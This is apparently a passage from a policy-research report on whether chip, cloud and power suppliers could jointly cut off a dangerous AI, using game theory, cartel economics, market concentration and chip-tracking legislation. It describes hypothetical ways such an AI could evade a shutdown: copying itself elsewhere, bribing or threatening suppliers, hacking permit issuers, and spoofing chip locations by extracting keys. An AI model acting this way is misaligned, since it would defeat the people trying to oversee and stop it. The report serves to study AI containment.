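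Talk works in the first case because nobody gains by lying. Morris and Shin show that it can fail when a player who does not intend to cooperate still benefits if others do. Such a player has a reason to encourage the others whatever it plans to do, so they can't rely on its promises. A cloud firm that would win its rivals' customers by staying open is in this position.

A coalition would do better to present its evidence of danger to all the suppliers at once than to each one separately, because a public presentation also tells each supplier what the others have heard. Morris and Shin found that this gives public information more influence than its content alone would justify. They note that briefings on conference calls with hundreds of traders move markets more than one-to-one briefings with the same content. But a public statement that the AI is probably safe would also have an outsized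 effect, even on suppliers with better information of their own.

One member can cause a willing group to fail. Two of the 200 students who knew the threshold contributed far less than they had pledged, and each caused their group to fail. If 1% of suppliers behaved like this, a joint refusal that needed all twenty suppliers in a layer would succeed 82% of the time.

### What could keep them serving

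Several ordinary features of business reduce the harm a supplier expects to bear. Insurance that covered 95% of its losses would cut H from 100 to 5, below the cost of refusing. Limited liability has a similar effect, since shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. Delay also reduces the expected harm, because a firm that refuses loses revenue this quarter, while the harm may come years later or after the managers have left. Suppliers would probably also doubt the evidence, which would reduce H further. With a 0.3 chance of danger, the condition from global games would require a harm of about 670 to each of twenty suppliers, instead of 200.

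Suppliers will also be unequally exposed to the risk. If nineteen would each lose 100 if the cutoff fails and the twentieth would lose only 5, the twentieth serves the AI, and the other nineteen then have no reason to refuse. An AI could create such an exception by paying one supplier to stay. A review by Hurlstone lists inequality in wealth and exposure to risk among the factors that influence whether groups avoid a catastrophe. Talking can help here as well. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone, White and Newell describe, the software made three poor players in each group of six contribute the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Groups that could not exchange pledges kept roughly to that pattern. When groups could exchange pledges, the rich players offered to make up the difference, and far more groups avoided the loss.

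Governments can also change the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If a country loses more from being shut out than it gains from free riding, it wants to join as long as the others do, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Suppliers who expect to deal with each other for years may be able to impose similar penalties themselves.

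Doubt seems the most serious of these obstacles because it would be greatest early on, when a cut-off would be most useful. A government could cover a supplier's losses within days, but nobody can make the evidence clear by decree.

### Which game fits which situation

In situation A, where a cooperative developer runs the model on machines it controls or rents, the suppliers' choices hardly depend on one another. The developer decides alone, weighing its lost revenue against its share of the harm. Its cloud providers lose little by switching off machines at its request.

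Situation B, in which the AI runs on known hardware and its operator will not or cannot stop it, can become an assurance game with few players. If three firms had to refuse, with H at 100 and c at 10, each would need to be only 32% sure that each of the others would refuse, and all three could join one call. But H may be small. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the agent was attacking hospitals and utilities, while the data centre operator would lose a tenant and might be sued if it refused. Such a firm would keep serving the AI even if it were sure that the others would refuse. If H were 6 and a government's promise of legal protection cut the cost of refusing from 10 to 4, joint refusal would become worthwhile, and the firms could then agree to it by talking.

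Situation C, where copies run in many unknown places, is closest to the prisoner's dilemma. Each supplier must spend money to search its own machines, but finding one copy removes only a little of the harm, and everybody shares the benefit. Nobody knows how many copies must go before the rest stop being dangerous. If a single surviving copy could do all the damage, the suppliers would know that every host had to refuse, but they would be no better off. Suppose that a thousand suppliers each host a copy and that each has an independent 1% chance of not knowing it. Even if every supplier that knew refused, the chance that all thousand would refuse is about one in 23,000.

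## Commercial rivalry and the stability of a joint refusal

Most of an AI's suppliers compete with one another and would keep competing during a cut-off. Each would have to trust its rivals not to take the business it had turned away. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, where firms agree to keep prices up or output down although each could earn more by secretly breaking the agreement. A coalition to cut off an AI resembles a cartel whose members agree not to sell to one customer.

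### How the prospect of future losses holds a cartel together

In the simplest theory, a cartel survives because its members expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose n identical firms share a profit of π in each period, so each gets π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price wins every customer and earns all of π once. By the next period the others have noticed and cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

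Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit due next period. Keeping the agreement is worth π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n and so on, which adds up to (π/n)/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth π. Firms therefore keep it if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 and twenty need at least 0.95, because in a larger group each firm has a smaller share and gains more by taking the whole market.

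For a refusal, let h be what a supplier gains in each period while the cut-off holds, meaning the harm it avoids minus the revenue it gives up. A defector earns g once by serving the AI, keeps that period's h because the AI needs time to recover, and gets nothing afterwards. Refusing is worth h/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth g + h, so the refusal holds if

g ≤ δh/(1 − δ)

In a price cartel, g is n − 1 times h, because a firm that undercuts the others takes all their shares. A coalition comes close to this case when a defector can take all the business the others have turned away.

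This result assumes that the suppliers are all alike, that no outsider can replace them, and that they discover a defection after exactly one period and then resume supply for good. Resuming supply is a strange punishment, since it sets a dangerous AI running again. The threat is believable if the defector can meet all the AI's needs alone, because the others then lose nothing more by resuming. But if the defector can meet only a tenth of those needs, the others would do better to keep refusing, and a defector that knows this has little to fear. The threat also fails against any supplier whose h is negative, because that supplier would prefer the cut-off to end.

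### Why a short emergency weakens the threat

The discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next period. Over weeks, ordinary interest hardly matters, so δ is roughly the probability that the emergency continues for another period. If the emergency is equally likely to end in each period and people expect it to last T periods, δ is 1 − 1/T, and the condition becomes g ≤ (T − 1)h.

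A period here is the time the others take to discover a defection. The table gives the largest g, as a multiple of h, at which refusing is still worthwhile, assuming g and h both build up at a steady daily rate.

| Time to discover a defection | Emergency expected to last 4 weeks | 12 weeks | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 27 | 83 | 727 |
| 1 week | 3 | 11 | 103 |
| 4 weeks | 0 | 2 | 25 |

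If a defection takes as long to discover as the emergency lasts, the threat of retaliation has no deterrent effect. A coalition can't choose how long an emergency lasts, but it may be able to detect defections sooner. In a four-week emergency, cutting detection time from a week to a day would let the coalition withstand nine times as much temptation to defect.

A fixed end date undermines a joint refusal more than a short expected duration does. In the last period, suppliers have no future cooperation to lose, so they all defect. Everyone can foresee this, so they have no reason to refuse in the period before either, and so on back to the start. A coalition could avoid this problem by promising to refuse until inspectors were satisfied, instead of announcing a thirty-day refusal.

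### Secret sales

The economist George Stigler (1964) argued that policing a collusive agreement is a problem of information. A firm that openly cuts its price provokes an immediate response, so the danger comes from secret cuts, which rivals can only infer from their own lost sales. Large buyers make secret cuts easier, because a seller can offer one of them a private deal.

Carlton and Peltzman (2010) use a dice game to illustrate the difficulty of telling cheating from bad luck in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*. A player who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds, and loses 20, may have been unlucky or may be playing with an unfair die. With a fair die and a 30% chance of losing each round, a player would lose 20 or more of 50 rounds about one time in twelve, 40 or more of 100 about one time in fifty, and 400 or more of 1,000 practically never. The evidence becomes decisive only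 after many rounds, and a coalition in an emergency, unlike firms in an ordinary market, probably would not have that many.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models colluding firms that see the market price but not their rivals' output, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. The firms agree that if the price falls below a set level, they will all compete fully for a while and then return to the agreement. Nobody cheats, because cheating makes a price war more likely, but price wars still break out when demand is poor. The firms have to fight them even though they know that everyone has probably been honest, because cheating would become safe if they let a low price pass.

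For a coalition, the equivalent of a low price is a sign that the suspect AI is still running. Suppose such a sign appears in a given week with probability a if everyone refuses and b if one supplier defects, and that the coalition dissolves when it sees one. The refusal then holds if

g ≤ δ(b − a)h / (1 − δ(1 − a))

With δ at 0.95, the coalition can withstand a g of up to 19 times h if it detects every defection. If signs of defection appear in 10% of honest weeks and 50% of weeks with a defection, the limit falls to about 2.6 times h. Even an honest coalition would have only a 12% chance of getting through twenty weeks without a false alarm. Green and Porter's firms can resume colluding after a price war, but an AI might use even a brief return of supply to copy itself elsewhere.

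A secret sale of compute could be hard to tell from carelessness. A cloud firm might rent machines to a reseller without asking who the final customer was, or leave an old account open and later call it an oversight. A chipmaker might sell to a dealer who resold to the AI's operator, a familiar way to evade export controls. The cloud firm could see the account and how heavily the machines were used, though not always what they were doing. The power company could see the building's load, and the chipmaker would know where it had shipped its chips. Rival suppliers would know only that the AI was still active, which could also mean that it was using hardware its operator already owned.

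An inspector with access to every supplier's billing, power and shipment records would make the signs much more reliable, raising b and lowering a. Even then, a supplier might serve the AI without knowing it, and the threat of punishment can't deter a mistake nobody has noticed.

### How long cartels last

Theory leaves open whether the temptation to cheat usually breaks up an agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many empirical studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted decades. Cheating and poor monitoring ended cartels only occasionally. The paper concluded that new competitors, and the need to renegotiate when economic conditions changed, were bigger problems.

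Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), separated cartels that the authorities broke up from those that ended through defection, quarrels or new entrants. The cartels in this sample lasted eight years on average, according to Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency*. Those with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to collapse. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, which suggests that punishment is more often a sign that an agreement is failing than a way to save it. Changes in an individual firm's discount rate also affected the risk of collapse, while market interest rates did not. A single supplier that is short of cash could therefore threaten a joint refusal.

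These averages probably overstate how long cartels last, because researchers mostly study the ones that lasted long enough to leave records or attract prosecutors. They are still some evidence that a joint refusal could survive cheating, which the simple theory treats as the main danger. They are weaker evidence that it could survive the entry of new suppliers, who never joined the refusal and so have no agreement to break.

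OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, has a longer public record than almost any private cartel. Its members have often pumped more than their quotas, and in 2024 Iraq and Kazakhstan promised to make up for their excess by cutting output later. The United Arab Emirates left on 1 May 2026 after 59 years. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, traces the departure to years of growing tension with other members. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reported that by September the country was pumping 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than the quota it would have had in May. One analyst attributed the rise to the exit, while another attributed it mainly to the country's willingness to take risks in restarting exports during the Iran war.

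The countries that stayed have not returned to unrestrained competition. Three months after the UAE left, Vindobona's *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) described the wider OPEC+ alliance, which includes Russia, as surprisingly able to act, although its members were still arguing over quotas. Their current restraint shows little about their discipline, because the war has kept most Gulf members well below their targets, according to MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026).

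Monitoring is difficult even for oil, which leaves in tankers, whereas compute can be supplied without a physical shipment. MarineLink gives two estimates of the Emirates' September output that differ by about 480,000 barrels a day, slightly more than the amount by which the country supposedly exceeded its quota. The state oil company disputes the data.

OPEC has survived a good deal of cheating because a partial cut in output still raises the price of oil. A coalition trying to cut off an AI can tolerate cheating only if a partial loss of compute would still stop the AI from doing harm.

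### What suppliers would lose today

The suppliers with the most to lose from a joint refusal are those that also own part of an AI developer. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including cloud services and a share of OpenAI's revenue, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. That was about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, as Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* noted, but only about 7% of the $331 billion in total revenue that Microsoft (2026) reported. Microsoft also owns 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion by CentrumXP's account, and OpenAI has promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

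Amazon and Google have similar ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing. Amazon held 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, and Google held 13.4%, worth about $147 billion. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and about $121 billion with Google over a little more than seven.

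The table compares the average monthly value of these sales with each owner's loss if a cut-off reduced the developer's value by 10%. The 10% is an invented figure.

| Supplier and developer | One month of sales | Loss if the stake falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2.0 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $14.7 billion |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $0.9 billion | $16.1 billion |

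Companies of this size could bear a month's lost sales. The possible loss on shares is about seven to eighteen times larger, and a supplier could trigger it just by revealing that it thought the AI was dangerous. That gives an owner a strong reason to wait for more evidence. But the shares would fall if the AI caused a disaster, so an owner could also lose money by doing nothing. An owner that was sure of the danger might be the first to want the AI stopped. Amazon and Google could not order that as shareholders, because their shares carry no votes.

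The chipmakers AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC also joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the listing. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that Nvidia alone committed $10 billion. If these chipmakers refused to sell to a suspect AI's operators, they would lose future orders and possibly some of this investment.

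Shared customers add to the cost of refusing. Many businesses use Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and Lichtenberg reports that such sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A cloud firm that withdrew the model would interrupt its own customers' work. If a rival still offered it, some of those customers would move, and many would not return after the emergency, so the defector's g would include years of their business. Developers have also been gaining alternative cloud providers. An April 2026 change to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon's cloud, so a coalition that once needed one firm's refusal might now need two.

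A cloud firm that cuts off a suspect AI can reduce its losses by using the machines itself or renting them to other customers. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud providers might put their own needs or other customers first. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure's revenue grew by more than 48% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. While demand is growing that fast, Microsoft could probably rent the machines to somebody else, but in a slump it would have to bear their cost alone. By June 2026, it owed $444 billion in future lease payments, for data centres among other things, according to its annual report.

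Some suppliers might gain from a cut-off. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that buy Claude, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. If Claude were the suspect AI, both could win customers by refusing to run it, which would make h larger and their refusal more stable. Other members would then have reason to doubt any warning from Google or Amazon. Anthropic's prospectus describes its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and an outsider would find it hard to tell which of these roles motivated a decision to refuse or to serve.

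### How a coalition differs from a cartel

A cartel has to hide from its customers and the authorities, but a coalition against a dangerous AI could work in the open, admitting inspectors and holding members to written commitments. It would probably have public support, at least from people who did not depend on the AI. Levenstein and Suslow found that international cartels became more likely to end after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up enforcement. A coalition might have legal protection, but without it a joint refusal to sell could itself break antitrust law. If governments covered suppliers' losses on terms settled in advance, the arrangement would work much like the compensation plans that helped cartels survive.

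A cut-off may also be over quickly. In situation B, where the AI runs on known hardware, the coalition needs to hold only until somebody has secured the machines, which might take a few weeks. Even a cartel that collapses within a year may last long enough.

The short horizon that makes this task easier also removes most of the threat of punishment, so the coalition would need another way to deter defection. Its members will still need one another when the emergency ends. A cloud firm that broke ranks might then wait longer for its next chips or lose government contracts. If the expected penalty P is at least as large as g, the refusal can hold even in an emergency too short for the ordinary threat to work. Governments are better placed than rivals to impose this penalty, because rivals have commercial reasons to accuse one another.

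In Situation C, with copies in many unknown places, a joint refusal would lose the advantage of being needed only for a short emergency. If someone has kept a copy of the weights, suppliers would have to keep refusing for as long as it could still be run. Their agreement would then have to last as long as a successful cartel, while new cloud firms opened, customers changed hands and the memory of the danger faded.

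## Market concentration in chips and cloud computing

The calculations so far have used hypothetical layers of two, twenty or two hundred suppliers, but one real layer has only one. The Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. ASML doesn't deal directly with anyone who runs an AI. It sells to chip factories, which make chips for designers such as Nvidia, whose customers include the cloud firms that rent machines to AI developers. If ASML refused to supply the factories, it would take years to affect a running AI, and in the meantime it would hurt everyone else who needed new chips.

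### From lithography machines to finished chips

ASML could act fastest by withholding maintenance, because its customers own their machines but rely on the company for parts and engineers. The US Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would use this dependence against China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that negotiators have softened the bill's servicing rule from a ban to requiring US permission. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so refusing service in China alone would still cost it a lot.

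Foundries are factories that make chips for other companies to sell. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put Taiwan's TSMC at 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. These figures include cheap chips for televisions and laptops, and TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is almost certainly higher. But according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought chips from the newest generation of manufacturing to market in early 2026, before TSMC did.

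AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. All three would have to withhold supply to stop AI chip production completely, but losing one would probably reduce the number of AI chips that manufacturers could finish, because demand is so high.

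Nvidia designs most of the finished AI chips, or accelerators, but its exact share is hard to state because Google builds accelerators largely for its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of this comes from its own chips. Google's chips would then make up nearly a fifth of the world total. Nvidia's share must be below the remaining four fifths or so, because AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei also make accelerators. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter export controls, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. An AI would therefore be more expensive to run on Huawei's chips, but an operator with enough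 of them could still run it.

Nvidia has the most say of these companies over who ends up with the chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on Nvidia's terms for neoclouds, newer cloud firms that mainly rent out AI chips. A neocloud must list its customers and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates it any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. TSMC has no comparable information about the final users. To stop one AI developer from getting chips, it would have to refuse Nvidia, and so all of Nvidia's customers, or persuade Nvidia to refuse that developer.

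### Measuring concentration

Economists often describe how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and twenty equal firms score 500. The table applies the index to TrendForce's foundry figures.

| Foundry | Share of revenue, Q2 2026 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 72.5 | 5,256 |
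| Samsung | 5.9 | 35 |
| SMIC | 5.4 | 29 |
| UMC | 3.9 | 15 |
| GlobalFoundries | 3.2 | 10 |
| Next five firms together | 5.5 | 8 |
| Total | 96.4 | 5,353 |

The remaining firms are too small to change the result. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally sized firms that would produce the same index, here just under two. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

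The score depends on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts that TSMC will have 44% of a wider market that also includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Under that definition, TSMC adds 1,936 points to the score instead of 5,256.

The index is also a poor guide to whether a refusal would work, because economists use it to judge a firm's power over prices. If one firm has 97% of a market and another has 3%, the index is 9,418, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly. But if a suspect AI needs only 1% of the market's output, the small firm can supply three times that amount, so the big firm's refusal would not cut the AI off.

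### Who owns the compute

Cloud computing is less concentrated than chipmaking. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives Amazon 28% of the market in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%. Their shares contribute 1,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the other providers would add fewer than 150 if none had more than 4%. For the second quarter of 2026, CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives the three a combined 67%, apparently using a narrower definition of the market.

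These figures cover all cloud spending, including ordinary websites and databases, so ownership of AI chips is a better measure of who could cut off an AI. In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29% belongs to Chinese companies, a few developers with their own machines, neoclouds such as CoreWeave, and a large group of unidentified buyers. Governments, universities and ordinary companies presumably make up much of that group. The estimates leave out smuggled chips, so the five companies' true share is probably a little lower.

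If all five refused, the effect would depend on how much compute the suspect AI needed. An AI that needed 2% of the world total could get it if about 7% of the compute the five don't control stayed available. One that needed 20%, perhaps to train a successor, would need more than two thirds of that compute, including machines in China and machines already busy with other work. The five could therefore block a very large training run, but they could not by themselves stop a modest number of copies from running.

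Many developers rent their computing power, which makes them easier to stop than one would guess from the ownership figures. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google. By refusing service, those two or three suppliers could quickly stop most of what either company runs. Google and Meta, by contrast, mostly use their own machines, as did the developer xAI before SpaceX bought it. If one of their models were the suspect AI and the company would not act, no separate cloud firm could switch it off, so the coalition would have to turn to the network and power companies. Microsoft also rents machines from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers, which helps a coalition because either Microsoft or the neocloud could stop a workload running on them.

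### Electricity

The United States has roughly 3,000 electric utilities, but nearly every building gets its power through the wires of one local company. Some states let customers choose who sells them electricity, but the same local company still delivers it. The industry therefore looks fragmented nationally, even though the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration is usually 10,000, its maximum, at a single data centre.

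A coalition that knows which building to cut off needs only one utility's cooperation, provided the site has no power plant of its own. The utility can't help the coalition find the building, because a meter doesn't show which AI model a customer is running. If the AI moves to another region, the coalition has to persuade a new utility. A cloud firm, by contrast, can refuse service at all its data centres in every country at once.

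The table compares how quickly a refusal in each layer would take effect and who else it would hurt. The times are rough.

| Layer | What a refusal would stop | How soon | Who else would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | New chip factories, and old ones if servicing stops | Years, or months without servicing | Every customer of those factories |
| Foundries | Production of new chips | Several months, because chips already in production could still be finished | Every customer of the chip designer |
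| High-bandwidth memory | Completion of new AI chips | When stocks run out | Every customer of the chip designer |
| Accelerators | Growth of the operator's computing power | Weeks for new deliveries, never for installed chips | The operator's other projects |
| Cloud computing | The AI's work on that firm's machines | Minutes to hours | Customers who use the AI |
| Electricity | Everything at one site | At once, or after a day or more on backup generators | Everyone else in the building |

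Apart from electricity, the most concentrated layers are also the slowest to affect a running AI.

### Keeping a hold on chips already sold

Chipmakers would matter much more in an emergency if they kept some control over chips after selling them. The mildest form of control is location verification. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Detours and busy networks can only add delay, so they can make a chip seem further away but never nearer. Using several servers in different places narrows down the chip's location.

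Tim Fist, a former engineer, told Reuters that location verification would show which country a chip was in, according to TechSpot. Researchers at CSET put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and location verification can't show who is using a chip over the internet. A well-resourced opponent might also make a chip appear to be somewhere else, for example by extracting its key and installing the key in another machine.

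Remote disabling would go further than location checks by stopping a chip unless somebody kept renewing its permission to run. The chipmaker or a regulator would issue signed permits and could cut off an AI by letting its chips' permits expire. If permits lasted a month and expired on different days, the AI would lose half its machines after about 15 days and the last of them after a month. Shorter permits would work faster, but then a brief failure at the issuer would stop harmless computers too. The issuer would still have to know which chips the AI was using, and location checks can't reveal that.

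### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, covers locating chips but not disabling them. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling to China, not to control AI. Representative Bill Foster first planned a bill that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, as Reuters reported in 2025. The draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes would instead forbid features that could disable a chip without due process, and leave the question of slowing chips down to a later study.

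The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee considered in March 2026 is also flexible about methods. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, but periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement even if the chips sent no signal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can hide chips, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice.

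The committee approved the bill in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reports that in July senior senators added it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for 18 months. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. None of the three bills is yet law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), one campaigner put the chance that at least a couple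 of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

On 30 November, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software that checks where a chip is and whether it is genuine. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect.

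Even if the Act passes, it would give a coalition little help against a suspect AI for several years. The mandate covers only chips sent or moved abroad, not those that stay in the United States. Many older chips would remain in use into the 2030s. The Act would mainly help by making Commerce and the chipmakers build a record of where exported chips are, which a coalition would need before it could disable any of them.

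### Objections to controls inside chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but put nothing in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. The evidence favours Foster on whether the technology can work, but it is much less clear whether it can withstand a determined attacker.

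Security is a more serious objection to remote disabling than to location checks. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could forge permits, and anyone who took over its servers could withhold them. A suspect AI skilled at hacking would have reason to attempt both, to keep its own machines running and shut down those of the people trying to stop it. Splitting the key between several organisations would make theft harder but would also slow a legitimate shutdown.

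Foreign customers may also refuse to buy chips that an American company or government can track or turn off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the worry that mandating such features could drive these customers away from US technology altogether. The coalition could then turn off chips more easily, but it would have fewer chips to turn off. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 probably strengthened that worry. Some buyers may accept tracking in order to get scarce chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a hardware company that serves Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval. He was responding to tracking, though, and chips that somebody else can turn off are much harder to sell.

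A government with the power to turn off foreign chips might also use it in a trade dispute or against its critics. Requiring a court's approval would limit this but would make shutdowns slower.

### Few to persuade and few to capture

Market concentration could make a joint cutoff easier, because a handful of companies can talk on one call. In the assurance game with a harm of 100 and a refusal cost of 10, each of five suppliers needs to be only 56% sure that each of the others will refuse, compared with 89% in a group of twenty. The five largest owners of compute also know one another well and already deal with the same governments.

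Concentration also lets each member do more damage by defecting. If a hundred firms each held 1% of the world's compute, an AI that bribed, deceived or threatened one of them into serving it would gain access to 1%. Google alone holds about a quarter. A large firm probably has better security and more to lose, but a failure there would be far worse.

Large suppliers can also influence the rules. Epoch AI notes that four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Nvidia and its biggest buyers have strong reasons to protect each other's business. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier chip bill. A coalition could also depend on a few individuals. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reportedly forced its chief executive to resign over a relationship with someone US officials believe is a Chinese spy,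 and reinstated him 11 days later. Martin's report does not link the relationship to any sale, but the episode shows how much can depend on one person's position at a company that supplies most of the industry.

Concentration has increased in recent years. TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 69% at the end of 2024 to 73% in early 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. The five largest owners' share of AI compute rose by eight percentage points in under two years. The three biggest cloud firms' share of the cloud market rose from 61% to 63% in the two years to late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025).

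New suppliers are growing despite this concentration. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, and OpenAI is now among the fastest-growing cloud providers. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, which would give it machines that no cloud firm could switch off. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in one quarter, though TrendForce attributes much of this to chips for laptops and other consumer goods. Export bans and tracking rules give China further reason to replace foreign suppliers. SMIC and Huawei could weaken a cut-off even with a small share of the world market, if they made enough chips for one suspect AI and its operator could get them. A refusal by TSMC and Nvidia would then no longer stop the AI from replacing its machines.

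## Rival states: acting together or alone

If a suspect AI could run on Chinese chips, a refusal by American and allied suppliers would stop it only if China's government also wanted it stopped. Governments can order, forbid or pay for supply, so a disagreement between two of them can keep a whole layer of the supply chain available to the AI, whatever the firms in that layer would prefer.

A government may doubt the evidence, especially if it comes from a rival's intelligence services, which rarely reveal how they got it. A reported incident in spring 2026 gave Beijing a reason for doubt. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, relays a CNN report that American special forces set out to board a Chinese cargo ship. An analyst's chatbot had written that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the intelligence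 report and found it baseless, and the military called off the operation. The story rests on CNN's four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

A government may also suspect that a rival's warning about an AI is a pretext. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and Huxiu's article notes that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American ones' output. Beijing could reasonably wonder whether an American warning about a Chinese AI was part of the same dispute. Or a government may hope to gain from the AI, by studying it or by letting it keep attacking the rival's companies.

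States also fear falling behind. Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up, according to *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), an Associated Press report on US-China talks. The gap is small by some measures. Huxiu's article cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a chatbot ranking, enough to win about 55% of head-to-head comparisons. With a gap this small, losing one leading model for a few months could change which country is ahead.

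### Relative gains

Political scientists call this last worry the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco gave it a simple form in 1988. A state that gains V from an agreement, while its rival gains W, values the agreement at

U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much it minds the rival gaining more.

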